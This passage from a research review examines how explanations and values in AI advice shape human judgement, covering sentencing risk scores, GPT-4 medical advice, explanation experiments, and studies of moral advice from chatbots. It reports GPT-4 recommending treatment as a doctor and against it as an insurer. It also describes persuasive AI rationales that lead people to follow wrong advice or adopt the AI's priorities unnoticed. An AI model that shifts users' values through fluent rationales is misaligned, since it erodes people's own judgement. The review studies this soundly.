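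Stevenson and Slobogin imagine two defendants who could easily receive the same score. James is 18 and is charged with marijuana possession. He has another such charge pending and once failed to appear in court. Carl is 40, is charged with aggravated assault, and has previous convictions for armed robbery and selling cocaine. The score could be accurate for both, since violent crime falls steeply with age. A judge who wanted only to prevent future crimes could reasonably treat them alike, but one who also wanted the sentence to reflect blame would treat them very differently.

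The judge can see that James is 18 but not how much of his score comes from his age. A label such as "high risk of violence" also suggests bad character, which is a fair inference from Carl's record but not from James's age. A judge might shorten James's sentence a little because he is young, then lengthen it because of a label he received mostly for being young. Even when the formula is public, judges may not know it well. In a survey of judges in Virginia, which publishes its scoring sheets, only 29% said they were very familiar with their risk assessment tool, and 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar.

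Stevenson and Slobogin suggest telling the judge which three factors contributed most to each score. For James these might be his age, the pending charge and the missed court date. This would help because the judge already has a view about how youth should affect a sentence and only needs to learn that the score depends heavily on age. Listing age as one input among many would not be enough, since a judge could easily assume that its effect is small.

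Some judges compensate without such a list. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges systematically departed from the algorithm's recommendations, which suggested they had other objectives. An earlier version of the paper reports that they were consistently lenient to young defendants despite the high risk of reoffending. But this doesn't show that the judges knew what had raised the scores. A judge who always reduces young defendants' sentences by the same amount would look lenient, even if the reduction was too small to cancel the effect of age on the score.

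Not all judges see youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Slobogin cite a review of about 60 studies, in which older offenders received longer sentences in 40% of the studies and shorter ones in 57%. A judge who thinks young offenders should spend their most dangerous years in prison may not object to the weight COMPAS gives to age.

### Medical advice from language models

Each of these systems has a stated outcome that a critic can look up and dispute, but a language model that gives medical advice has none. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how values enter such a model at several stages. Developers choose the texts from which it learns to predict the next word. They then hire people to write good answers for it to imitate, and others to rank its answers so that further training can favour the kind people prefer. OpenAI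 used only about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model of this type. Their rankings reflected many judgements about what makes a good answer, but nobody had to write down how much a small benefit to a patient should count against its cost.

Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4, then a leading model, on the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short for his age but had no known disorder to explain it. Growth hormone might add a little to his adult height, but it would require two years of daily injections and carry a small risk of side effects. They gave the model the same facts three times, asking it to respond once each as the boy's doctor, his insurance company and his parents. According to JournalFeed's *Medical AI*, a summary for clinicians, the model argued for the treatment as the doctor and against it as the insurer.

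This single case, from a model now several generations old, doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Isaac Kohane, who co-wrote the paper, was still presenting the problem to medical innovators a year later. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a case from his talk in which the AI's clinical and moral judgement changed with the frame of reference, even though the patient and the facts stayed the same.

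Most people who ask for medical advice don't assign the model a role. They get a default answer, which also reflects some way of weighing benefits, risks and costs. The model might advise the boy's parents against treatment and accurately explain that his hormone level is close to normal, the likely gain is small, and the injections carry some risk. Nothing in that explanation would show them that the model could have used the same facts to recommend treatment.

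The parents could find out by asking the same question from several points of view. If the recommendation changed while the answers agreed about the medical facts, they would know that it depended on more than those facts. They would have to check for that agreement, since a model that responds as an insurer might also give a lower estimate of how much the boy would grow.

Another approach is to tell users about a system's values in advance. A paper led by Kohane in the journal *NEJM AI* proposes labels for this purpose, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. A label might show that a tool prioritizes saving money, patients' autonomy or aggressive treatment. Labels should work best for a tool that does one job consistently. It would be hard to write an accurate label for a chatbot whose priorities change with the wording of a request.

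### The argument for value-flexible medical AI

In *Computer knows best?*, the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argues that medical AI should adapt to each patient's values. McDougall writes that doctors spent decades moving from "doctor knows best" towards making decisions with patients, and that a system with fixed, hidden values, such as Watson for Oncology, could reverse that progress. A "value-flexible" system would respond to the patient's own goals for treatment. McDougall thinks it could even improve on current practice by giving doctors and patients a chance to discuss what the treatment is for.

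The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci disputed this argument, in an exchange that Debrabander and Mertes revisited in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021). One of his objections is that machine learning could make medicine more personal, because large amounts of data can show which treatments suit which patients. That is a good reply to the complaint that an algorithm treats everyone alike, but medical records mostly show what happened to similar patients. They could help to predict how a woman with a particular tumour would respond to chemotherapy, but not whether she would accept months of nausea for a chance of living longer. For that, a system would need her own answer, or answers from other people who had been asked the same question.

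Di Nucci also objects that McDougall fails to distinguish between giving advice based on evidence and making the decision. The patient and the doctor can still reject what Watson recommends, so the system does not take away the patient's autonomy. This objection is strongest for a system that reports the expected survival and side effects of each treatment and leaves the patient to compare them. A system that ranks the treatments has already compared them by some standard. A patient with other priorities can reject its first choice, but she has no reason to do so if she thinks the ranking rests only on medical evidence.

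## How well explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes

A patient who doubts a survival figure in a ranking of treatments can look it up. Because factual errors can be checked against known answers, researchers have been able to run more than a hundred experiments on how people use AI advice, many of which tested whether explanations help people catch mistakes. Explanations have mostly helped less than designers hoped, for reasons that are also relevant to value disagreements.

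### The first experiments

According to the review of earlier work in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Designers had expected people to read the AI's reasons, notice the bad ones and overrule the advice that depended on them. The review also cites an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which showing people how a model had reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors. Participants seemed to concentrate on the model's reasoning and look less closely at the case.

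Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people miss an AI's mistakes partly because checking takes effort. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier experiment in which an AI summarized a passage and explained its summary. People could check its work by doing the reading task themselves or by studying the summary and explanation, but both were equally hard, so Vasconcelos was not surprised that they accepted the AI's answer. On this view, people will use an explanation if it makes checking easier than doing the task.

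Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld (2024) emphasize verifiability, meaning whether an explanation lets the user confirm or reject the answer. A line drawn through a maze is easy to verify, since tracing a way out takes seconds even though finding one may take minutes. Few explanations of medical or financial advice are this easy to check. According to their paper's title, explanations "rarely enable complementary performance", which means a person and an AI together doing better than either would alone.

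Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. About half of the 370 comparisons in their meta-analysis included an explanation, and Guo and colleagues note that explanations did not significantly improve decisions. A few kinds of explanation could still work, since this result is an average over many kinds.

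### More correct decisions without better detection

The 2026 used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how explanations can improve decisions without helping people catch errors. Each of the 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, technical details and a verdict from the language model GPT-5.1, which was correct on 75% of the listings by the standard of three car experts. Half of the participants also read an explanation. Independently of that split, half saw two extra verdicts from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details.

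Explanations raised the share of correct decisions from 61.8% to 63.9% among people who saw only the overall verdict, and from 63.1% to 66.9% among those who saw the extra verdicts. But people overruled wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). The improvement came from people following correct advice more often, 74.6% of the time with explanations compared with 69.9% without.

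Because the AI was right three times out of four, following it more often was bound to raise accuracy. People followed right advice 4.7 points more often, which added about 3.5 points to overall accuracy (0.75 × 4.7), while they overrode wrong advice 2.3 points less often, which lowered it by about 0.6 (0.25 × 2.3). Anyone who had followed the AI every time would have scored about 75%, more than any of the four groups.

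The d′ measure introduced for the strep example can separate these two effects. Here a hit means following right advice and a false alarm means following wrong advice.

| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 60.0% | 0.27 |
| Explanation | 74.6% | 62.3% | 0.35 |
| No extra verdicts | 69.8% | 58.1% | 0.31 |
| Extra verdicts | 74.7% | 64.2% | 0.30 |

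All four values of d′ are low. The small rise with explanations may be due to chance, since the researchers found no reliable difference between the effect on right advice and the effect on wrong advice. The experiment was too small to settle this, because each participant saw only about four listings on which the AI was wrong. The results are compatible with explanations reducing the odds of a correct override by almost a third or raising them by a fifth.

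The extra verdicts had a clearer and worse effect. When the photograph verdict and the technical verdict agreed, people who could see the agreement overruled wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who could not. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was no more accurate when the two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model and could easily share a mistake, but participants apparently treated them as independent evidence. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing the disagreement did not change what people did.

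### Rationales written by language models

A language model can write a fluent case for almost any answer, and the writing itself might affect how people respond. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a short profile and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three-quarters also read a rationale that the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each person judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

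None of the rationales detectably changed accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral rationale than when they saw the prediction alone. The persuasive style had a similar effect that fell just short of significance. The extreme style had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. These results did not support the researchers' prediction that stronger persuasion would increase reliance and lower accuracy.

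An exploratory analysis suggests why accuracy didn't rise. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some sense of when to doubt it. People who also saw a rationale followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong ones. Suppose the rationale said that a student would pass because she studied five to ten hours a week and had missed only two classes. A participant could confirm both facts in the profile, but that wouldn't show whether such students usually pass.

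Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues at first reported that people caught 16.2% of a model's errors when they saw a fluent explanation and 37.5% when they saw only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right, according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026). They called this a "persuasion paradox", but dropped the phrase when they revised the paper in August 2026. The two percentages stayed, but differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not statistically significant (p = .055), and the new abstract concludes that "no single support strategy is universally effective." A p-value this close to the usual .05 cutoff is weak evidence either way. Confidence scores are worth testing further, but the result doesn't establish that explanations stop people from finding errors.

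### The MIT Solve experiment

A field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that funds ventures with a social purpose, included some judgements with no right answer, whereas car prices and exam results have at least an approximate one. In 2024 the programme invited proposals for making health care more equal, and 228 people screened 48 of them to decide which should go on to the next round. The study counted 72 of the screeners as experts, meaning MIT Solve's employees, sponsors and reviewers. The other 156 came from its wider community.

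The researchers compared three conditions: no AI assistance, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and the recommendation with a written rationale. Each screener was randomly assigned to two of these conditions, and together they made 3,002 decisions.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, gave the first account of the results. It reported that screeners with either kind of AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal. When GPT-4 based its recommendation on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, screeners followed it about equally often with and without a rationale. When it used subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, they followed it 12 points more often if it gave a rationale. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

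One plausible reason is that a screener can check a fact in the application but can't look up whether an idea is original enough to deserve a chance. Records of mouse clicks partly support this. When a recommendation to fail a proposal rested on objective grounds, screeners who engaged with it more closely were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had a rationale to examine. When the grounds were subjective, closer engagement went with more agreement, as Lane and colleagues also reported. But the link with agreement was strongest when there was no rationale, so persuasive writing can't be the whole cause. Screeners who already doubted a recommendation may also have clicked more because they were looking for grounds to reject it.

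Later versions of the study were more critical of the rationale. In 2024, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* called AI assistance with a rationale "particularly effective" because people were more willing to follow it, though it also warned of uncritical acceptance. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) treated the same willingness as a problem. Both groups with AI assistance made better decisions than the group without it, but adding a rationale made people more likely to follow the AI without improving their decisions further. It also appeared to lead people to reject promising but unconventional proposals.

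*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that the researchers go further in the 2026 version, concluding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with a rationale did not. With a rationale, people became especially willing to follow advice to reject a proposal, even when the advice was wrong. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the same version by the consultancy Okoone, adds that people in both AI groups agreed with GPT-4 about 75% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had not seen its recommendations. Most of the AI's influence therefore came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale did harm mainly when the AI advised rejection.

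The 2026 version used the verdict of four human experts as its answer key. That is a reasonable standard for technical feasibility, but on subjective criteria it counts differences in priorities as errors. If a screener cared more about originality than the panel did and passed a strange proposal that the panel would have rejected, the study would count this as a false positive, even if the screener and the panel agreed about every fact.

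According to Okoone, the rationale led screeners to let through fewer weak proposals but reject "substantially" more good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each mistake is relative to the other. Suppose a rationale led screeners to stop ten more weak proposals but also reject five more good ones. That would be an improvement if both mistakes were equally bad. If losing a good proposal were three times as bad as reading a weak one, the rationale would do more harm than good, because the five lost proposals would count as 15 against a benefit of 10.

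In effect, the rationale made screeners reject proposals on weaker grounds. Some of them may have wanted to give doubtful ideas a second look, and so disagreed with the AI's values without noticing. The experiment can't show how many did, because it compared their decisions with the panel's verdicts and not with their own priorities.

### What an ideal decision-maker would gain

Guo and colleagues' mathematical framework suggests that some experiments had little chance of finding a benefit. Let R be the average score of an ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the available evidence relates to the outcome and always takes the best action. Let x be a patient's record, ŷ the model's prediction and z the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that

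R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ)

The software computes the explanation from the record and the prediction, so the explanation adds nothing for someone who can already draw every conclusion from those two. It can help only people who would otherwise miss something in them. For example, a physician might overlook a shadow on an X-ray until the software highlights it.

Researchers can therefore estimate the largest possible benefit before they recruit participants. They compare the ideal score of someone who has the full record with the ideal score of someone who knows only how common the disease is. If the gap is small, finding no benefit is only weak evidence against the explanation. In the biopsy example, the gap was about 0.12 points, roughly a quarter of the lower score, so there was real room for improvement. The researchers can then measure how much of the gap people close unaided and how much more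 they close with an explanation.

Guo and colleagues also compared how much different explanations revealed about the disease on their own. Showing the physician a similar earlier patient was more informative than scoring the parts of the record that drove the prediction. Both were much less informative than the record itself, so the physician would still have to study the patient.

The equation assumes that the user can see everything the model used. But a chatbot may have information about the firm or the industry that the parent considering a new job lacks. Its explanation can then give the parent new information, such as a round of layoffs last spring, but the parent has to find out whether it is true.

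### Something to check the explanation against

An explanation helps people catch an error when it includes a claim that the advice depends on and that they can check without relying on the AI. If the chatbot says it assumed a salary of $85,000, the parent can check the offer letter. If it says the new job has better prospects for growth, the parent has no comparable source to check and may have to judge by how convincing the explanation sounds. The MIT Solve researchers, in a passage quoted by Wright, call this "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

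Access to independent information can matter more than the explanation. The Allegheny County call workers departed from many wrong risk scores without being given an explanation, because they had heard the call and could open the family's records. Expertise can also help people catch errors. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes research on diagnosing skin cancer in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. The MIT Solve experts did not have a similar advantage, perhaps because working for or sponsoring a programme doesn't teach people to judge medical inventions.

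In an experiment reported in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), explanations improved participants' accuracy because they complemented private information the participants already had. Participants still undervalued the explanations, apparently because they didn't think through how each possible explanation would combine with what they knew.

People who trust an AI more may be less likely to look for outside evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they were willing to rely on the AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and made somewhat more use of its explanations (0.26). Those who used the underlying evidence tended to report less reliance. These are only correlations, and people may well have used the evidence because they already distrusted the AI.

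The outside evidence also has to be independent. *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026) reports that MIT researchers found working with an AI can make decisions worse when people mistake repeated evidence for a second opinion. If the parent and the chatbot both rely on the same flattering article about the firm, their agreement about its prospects is weaker evidence than it seems.

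People can sometimes catch a mistake without an outside check, because the AI's explanation contradicts itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. For example, someone who reads that a job is both "fully remote" and "a short drive away" can tell that something is wrong without consulting anything else. This works only if the AI's mistakes produce inconsistencies, and fluent models can be wrong without contradicting themselves.

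### What could serve as a check on values

Even an accurate confidence score wouldn't help the parent notice a difference in values. The chatbot could be 99% sure of the salary and the hours and still value family time at $20 an hour. An offer letter can't show what that hour should be worth, so the parent needs some record of their own priorities that didn't come from the chatbot's explanation.

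The simplest check uses a note written before asking for advice. Suppose the parent has written that they wouldn't give up an hour with the family for less than $50. If the chatbot then explains that its advice holds only for someone who values the hour at less than $30, the parent can compare the two numbers as easily as they could check a salary. This works only if the explanation is specific about how much weight the advice gives each value, just as a factual explanation has to be specific about its assumptions.

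People probably need to write down their reasons as well as their verdict. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, both before and after an AI argued against it. They deferred to the AI whether or not it used a warm tone or tailored its explanations to them. The researchers had deliberately chosen a decision about which people had no prior knowledge or opinion. People can easily abandon an answer they had no particular reason to give, but a parent who has written down why they refused can weigh that reason against the chatbot's case.

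Past choices are another possible check. A parent who turned down overtime at $40 an hour last year has some evidence that free evenings are worth more than that to them, and a chatbot's arguments can't change what they chose. But the parent may have refused because of a bad back, or may have taken on a mortgage since then.

In Chan's main experiment, participants acted as lenders and received an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations revealed that the AI penalized borrowers who were female or not white, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximizing recommendation. If they believed that lenders should not penalize anyone on those grounds, they didn't need to know the size of the penalty to object to it. This looks much more like noticing a value disagreement than catching an error, since following the AI would have made more money. But when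 participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations, which suggests that some people may prefer not to learn that they disagree with profitable advice.

Researchers who record only accuracy can easily misread objections to an AI's values. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people read short biographies and an AI predicted whether each person was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words such as "he" and "she" than when it highlighted words about the job. These overrides were no more accurate than the others. That is a failure if participants suspected that gender had led the AI to a wrong answer. But they may instead have thought an AI shouldn't use gender at all, even when its answer was right, and the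 overrides alone can't show which reason a participant had.

Users need to know less about an AI if it reports only a probability, as Jeffrey recommended. Ana can then apply her own threshold without learning the designers'. Leaving the decision to the user in this way may help more with value disagreements than defending a recommendation at length.

All of these checks are less secure than an offer letter, which stays the same however well the chatbot argues. If the parent accepts a wrong salary figure because of the chatbot's rationale, they will discover the error when the first payslip arrives. But a rationale that persuades the parent to care less about evenings at home may bring their priorities into line with the chatbot's, and without the earlier note the parent may not realize that the two ever differed.

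## What people do with the reasons given for moral advice

People also ask chatbots moral questions, such as whether to honor a promise to a relative that has become hard to keep. Many of these questions have no agreed correct answer. In experiments, people have followed moral advice about as readily without reasons as with them, even though reasons show which values the advice rests on and should help people follow only the advice that reflects their own priorities.

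### Advice with and without an argument

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people about a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. Before judging whether pushing him would be right, participants read advice for or against it that the researchers had obtained from ChatGPT in December 2022. Some participants saw only ChatGPT's recommendation, while others also saw its argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

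| Adviser | Argument shown | Thought pushing was right, if advised to push | Thought pushing was right, if advised not to | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The advice had a large effect, but adding an argument didn't increase it. The effect was slightly smaller with an argument, though that may be due to chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that arguments probably added no more than about three points to the effect.

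The measured effect of the advice itself is probably too large, because the researchers analysed only participants who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. That would tend to exclude people who had ignored the advice. But it doesn't explain why the arguments added so little.

These results don't rule out that arguments made people more selective about which advice they accepted. Suppose half the participants cared most about the number of lives saved and half about never using a person as a means to an end. Without an argument, 60% of each group might accept advice to push. If the advice came with an argument about the number of lives saved, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second might accept it. The overall rate would be 60% either way, even though the argument had helped people judge whether the advice fit their values. Krügel and colleagues could not check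 for this because they did not record participants' values beforehand.

An argument also has little to reveal in the bridge dilemma. Everyone knows that either one person or five will die, so a recommendation to push, even without an argument, already shows that the adviser puts the five lives first. But in the parent's case, a recommendation to take the job could come from an AI that valued an hour with the family at $29 or at nothing. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether arguments expose a hidden tradeoff, though it is a good test of whether they persuade people. It also suggests that seeing the tradeoff isn't enough to make people resist advice.

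### Why the arguments made so little difference

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people accept moral advice as an easy way out of a painful choice and find a justification afterwards. In *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, they write more cautiously that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

Krügel and colleagues asked participants to rate the advice after judging the dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95) than without one (3.29), but they were no more likely to follow it, which suggests that plausibility wasn't why they followed it. Among those who followed advice that included an argument, people who thought it came from ChatGPT found it more plausible (4.31) than people who thought it came from a moral adviser (3.79), although the advice was identical. They also saw their adviser as having less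 moral authority. Krügel and colleagues conclude that these participants could not justify their choice by pointing to the adviser's authority, so they told themselves that the advice was convincing.

Another possibility is that the ChatGPT label made the advice seem more plausible from the start, perhaps because people expect computers to be logical or were impressed that a computer could argue at all. Krügel and colleagues think it unlikely that plausibility came first, because they assigned participants to groups at random. But random assignment doesn't prevent a label from changing how people read the text below it.

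If people only wanted an excuse to be selfish, even absurd advice should sway them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. In the third experiment, 663 people gave their view on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one, chatted with an AI about other problems, then read its advice and answered again. The AI always recommended the selfish option, with sensible reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones, such as that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if they are sold too cheaply.

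People who read a recommendation without reasons moved about 7 points towards the selfish option, and those who read sensible reasons moved about 10. Ridiculous reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. The difference between sensible reasons and none was not statistically significant, but the estimate was imprecise. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, sensible reasons could have added as much as about 7 points, which would double the effect of the recommendation alone. The version without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the $300 offer, so readers could easily have supplied the main selfish reason themselves.

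The backfiring counts against the idea that people will take any way out of a dilemma. The laptop dilemma itself also counts against it, since few people would be desperate to escape it. Landes and colleagues propose instead that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and follow it unless something looks wrong. Wolff's dissertation, which reports four studies of moral advice from humans and AI systems, reaches a similar conclusion and describes following the advice as a way to save effort. In one of the studies, people often changed their decision when the advice opposed it, especially if they found the advice helpful.

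A quick check of this kind would catch an argument about sentient laptops, but not a sensible argument based on someone else's priorities, because nothing in it looks wrong. For someone who puts money ahead of keeping their word to an uncle, "The extra $100 could pay for a course" is a good reason to break the promise. A reader with the opposite priorities has to ask whether the reason is good enough for them.

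### How well people judge the influence on themselves

In an earlier study, *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked people whether they would have judged the dilemma the same way without advice. Of the 767 people whose answers were analysed, 80% said they would have. That figure alone doesn't show that anyone was mistaken, since many may well have agreed with the advice already.

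Comparing people who received opposite advice gives better evidence. The researchers assigned the advice at random, so without it both groups should have judged the dilemma in much the same way. But when participants reported what they would have thought without advice, their answers leaned towards the advice they had read. Many had apparently adopted ChatGPT's position and believed they had held it all along. Participants were less confident about other people, and only 67% thought that the other participants would have made the same judgement without advice.

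This is a problem for anyone hoping that users will report a value disagreement, because a participant who had adopted the AI's position would presumably say that its values matched their own. In the laptop experiment, too, participants mostly said that the advice had not affected their answer.

People also follow advice from AIs whose morals they trust less than a human's. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) gave participants difficult decisions about drones in search-and-rescue and military missions. Participants considered a human expert more morally trustworthy than an AI but accepted the AI's recommendations more often. This may have been reasonable, because they also considered the AI more capable, and an adviser with doubtful morals could still be better at predicting the missions' uncertain outcomes, such as how many people a drone would save.

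*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military decisions, found similar distrust among people who agreed with a robot's recommendation. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths. These may have been their real reasons, but the 2023 study shows that people can sincerely mistake an adviser's view for their own.

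Distrusting an AI also didn't protect people from its influence in the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, which had 490 participants. Half of them first chatted with an AI that gave useless advice, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of a group project. Participants rated this AI far below one that gave useful advice, but its later advice on a moral dilemma changed their views about as much.

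The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research in which people trusted AI advisers less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed for the best overall result even if that meant harming someone. Trust ratings can therefore show that people dislike an adviser's values, but not that they will resist its next recommendation.

### Advisers with similar and different values

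Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, asked participants to decide which patients should receive a kidney. Some participants saw no recommendations, while others saw recommendations from an AI whose ethical preferences were similar or dissimilar to their own. The dissimilar AI had a larger overall effect on people's decisions. But when people disagreed with the AI about a case, they were more likely to change their decision if the AI had similar preferences.

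These results are compatible because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose that in 100 cases the similar AI disagrees with a participant 10 times, and the participant gives way half the time, which changes 5 decisions. If the dissimilar AI disagrees 40 times and the participant gives way only a quarter of the time, 10 decisions change. The participant is less likely to give way to the dissimilar AI in any one disagreement, but ends up further from their original priorities.

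Participants switched more often with the similar AI, but not because they thought it shared their values. Narayanan and colleagues attribute the effect to the values that the AI displayed through its recommendations. This may happen because an AI with similar weights disagrees with a person only when the options are almost equally good by that person's standards. Ana, the sore-throat patient, takes antibiotics if the chance of strep is above 25%. An AI with a threshold of 20% disagrees with her only when the chance is between 20% and 25%. At 22%, taking the antibiotics would leave her just 0.12 points worse off by her own standards (0.22 × 3 − 0.78 × 1 = −0.12). An AI with a threshold of 10% would also recommend them at 12%, where they would leave her 0.52 points worse off. She would switch more often with the first AI, even if she had never thought about either AI's values.

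If so, people may have resisted a dissimilar AI only because they felt more strongly about the cases in which it disagreed with them, so their resistance doesn't show that they noticed a value disagreement. Researchers could test this by comparing equally close cases, or by asking participants what they think the AI cares about. Telling participants the AI's values in advance would be a different experiment, because in this study they could learn those values only from its recommendations.

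Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), in *More Similar Values, More Trust?*, asked people how similar an AI's values were to their own. The 89 participants first completed a questionnaire, based on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, that measured how important ten basic values were to them, such as security, achievement and benevolence (care for people close to you). Each participant then played a hostage-rescue game and received suggestions from five AI agents. The first agent promoted the participant's two most important values, the second the next two, and so on down to the two least important.

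Contrary to this order, participants rated the second agent as more similar to themselves than the first. The researchers' suggestions may not have expressed the values clearly, or the questionnaire may have missed what participants cared about during a rescue. Either way, people's sense of sharing an agent's values was a poor guide to how well those values matched their questionnaire answers.

Participants still gave higher trust ratings to agents they rated as more similar to themselves, with a correlation of 0.46. But they gave both ratings right after reading the same suggestion, so a general liking for an agent could have raised both. A user who feels that an AI shares their values may therefore trust it more without good evidence that it shares them.

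### Agreeing with a decision and agreeing with its reasons

People can also mistake agreement about a decision for agreement about values. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 participants read an AI's step-by-step reasoning about moral scenarios. The researchers had inserted omissions, contradictions and invented details into the reasoning. Participants often trusted the AI if they agreed with its conclusion, even when its reasoning was flawed, and a confident tone made them scrutinize the reasoning less. The inserted flaws were errors rather than differences in values, but someone who stops reading closely once they agree with a conclusion could miss either.

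Park and colleagues separated the two kinds of agreement in their 2026 experiment, which included 121 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. In one of its eight dilemmas, a burned-out worker has to choose between their best friend Maya's 30th birthday party and preparing for an important presentation. The researchers had a language model argue for each option from each of two values:

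| | Argument from care for a friend | Argument from personal success |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the party | Maya needs your support at an anxious moment | Handling competing commitments builds your reputation |
| Stay home and prepare | You can give Maya proper attention when you are rested | The presentation is a test of your competence |

Each participant first completed a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. For those who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement, the researchers treated going to the party as the decision their values favoured. One AI adviser then recommended the party for Maya's sake, matching both the participant's favoured decision and their reasons. Another recommended it for the sake of the participant's reputation, matching only the decision. A third recommended staying at home for the sake of the friendship, matching only the reasons. Each adviser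 kept the same role throughout, so participants could get to know it.

An adviser that recommends the party for the wrong reasons may give unwelcome advice later. If Maya were having a quiet dinner that nobody else would hear about, an adviser that cared about reputation would have little reason to recommend going. A participant who had judged the adviser only by its advice about the party would not have expected this.

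After reading all three replies to a dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. In 40% of cases they chose the one that shared their reasons but made the opposite decision, in 31% the one that matched both, and in 29% the one that made the same decision for other reasons. The first was chosen statistically significantly more often than each of the other two. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that still starts from what they care about.

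A less flattering explanation is that some participants may have liked being given an unselfish reason to do what they already wanted. The questionnaire measured what participants valued in general, and the researchers never asked what they would do. Of the 121 participants, 107 put concern for others ahead of success and power. In dilemmas between the two, the adviser that shared participants' reasons therefore usually recommended the self-interested option and gave an unselfish argument for it. It might tell someone to take a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because they could improve the company from inside. Someone who secretly wants the job would be glad to hear this. Park and colleagues report that the preference for this adviser was stronger in dilemmas of this kind, which fits both explanations but fits this one better. An AI that tailors its explanations to the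 user's criteria could make many other recommendations attractive in the same way.

### Asking an adviser and letting it act

Participants then considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as settling a disagreement with someone close to them or choosing which job candidates should advance, without seeing what the advisers would say. This time they could refuse to use any adviser. They refused in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about whom to let draft a message they could edit, and 38% about whom to let act for them. Consulting and acting involved the same six tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% can't be due to the tasks. The drafting tasks were different, so the 27% is harder to compare.

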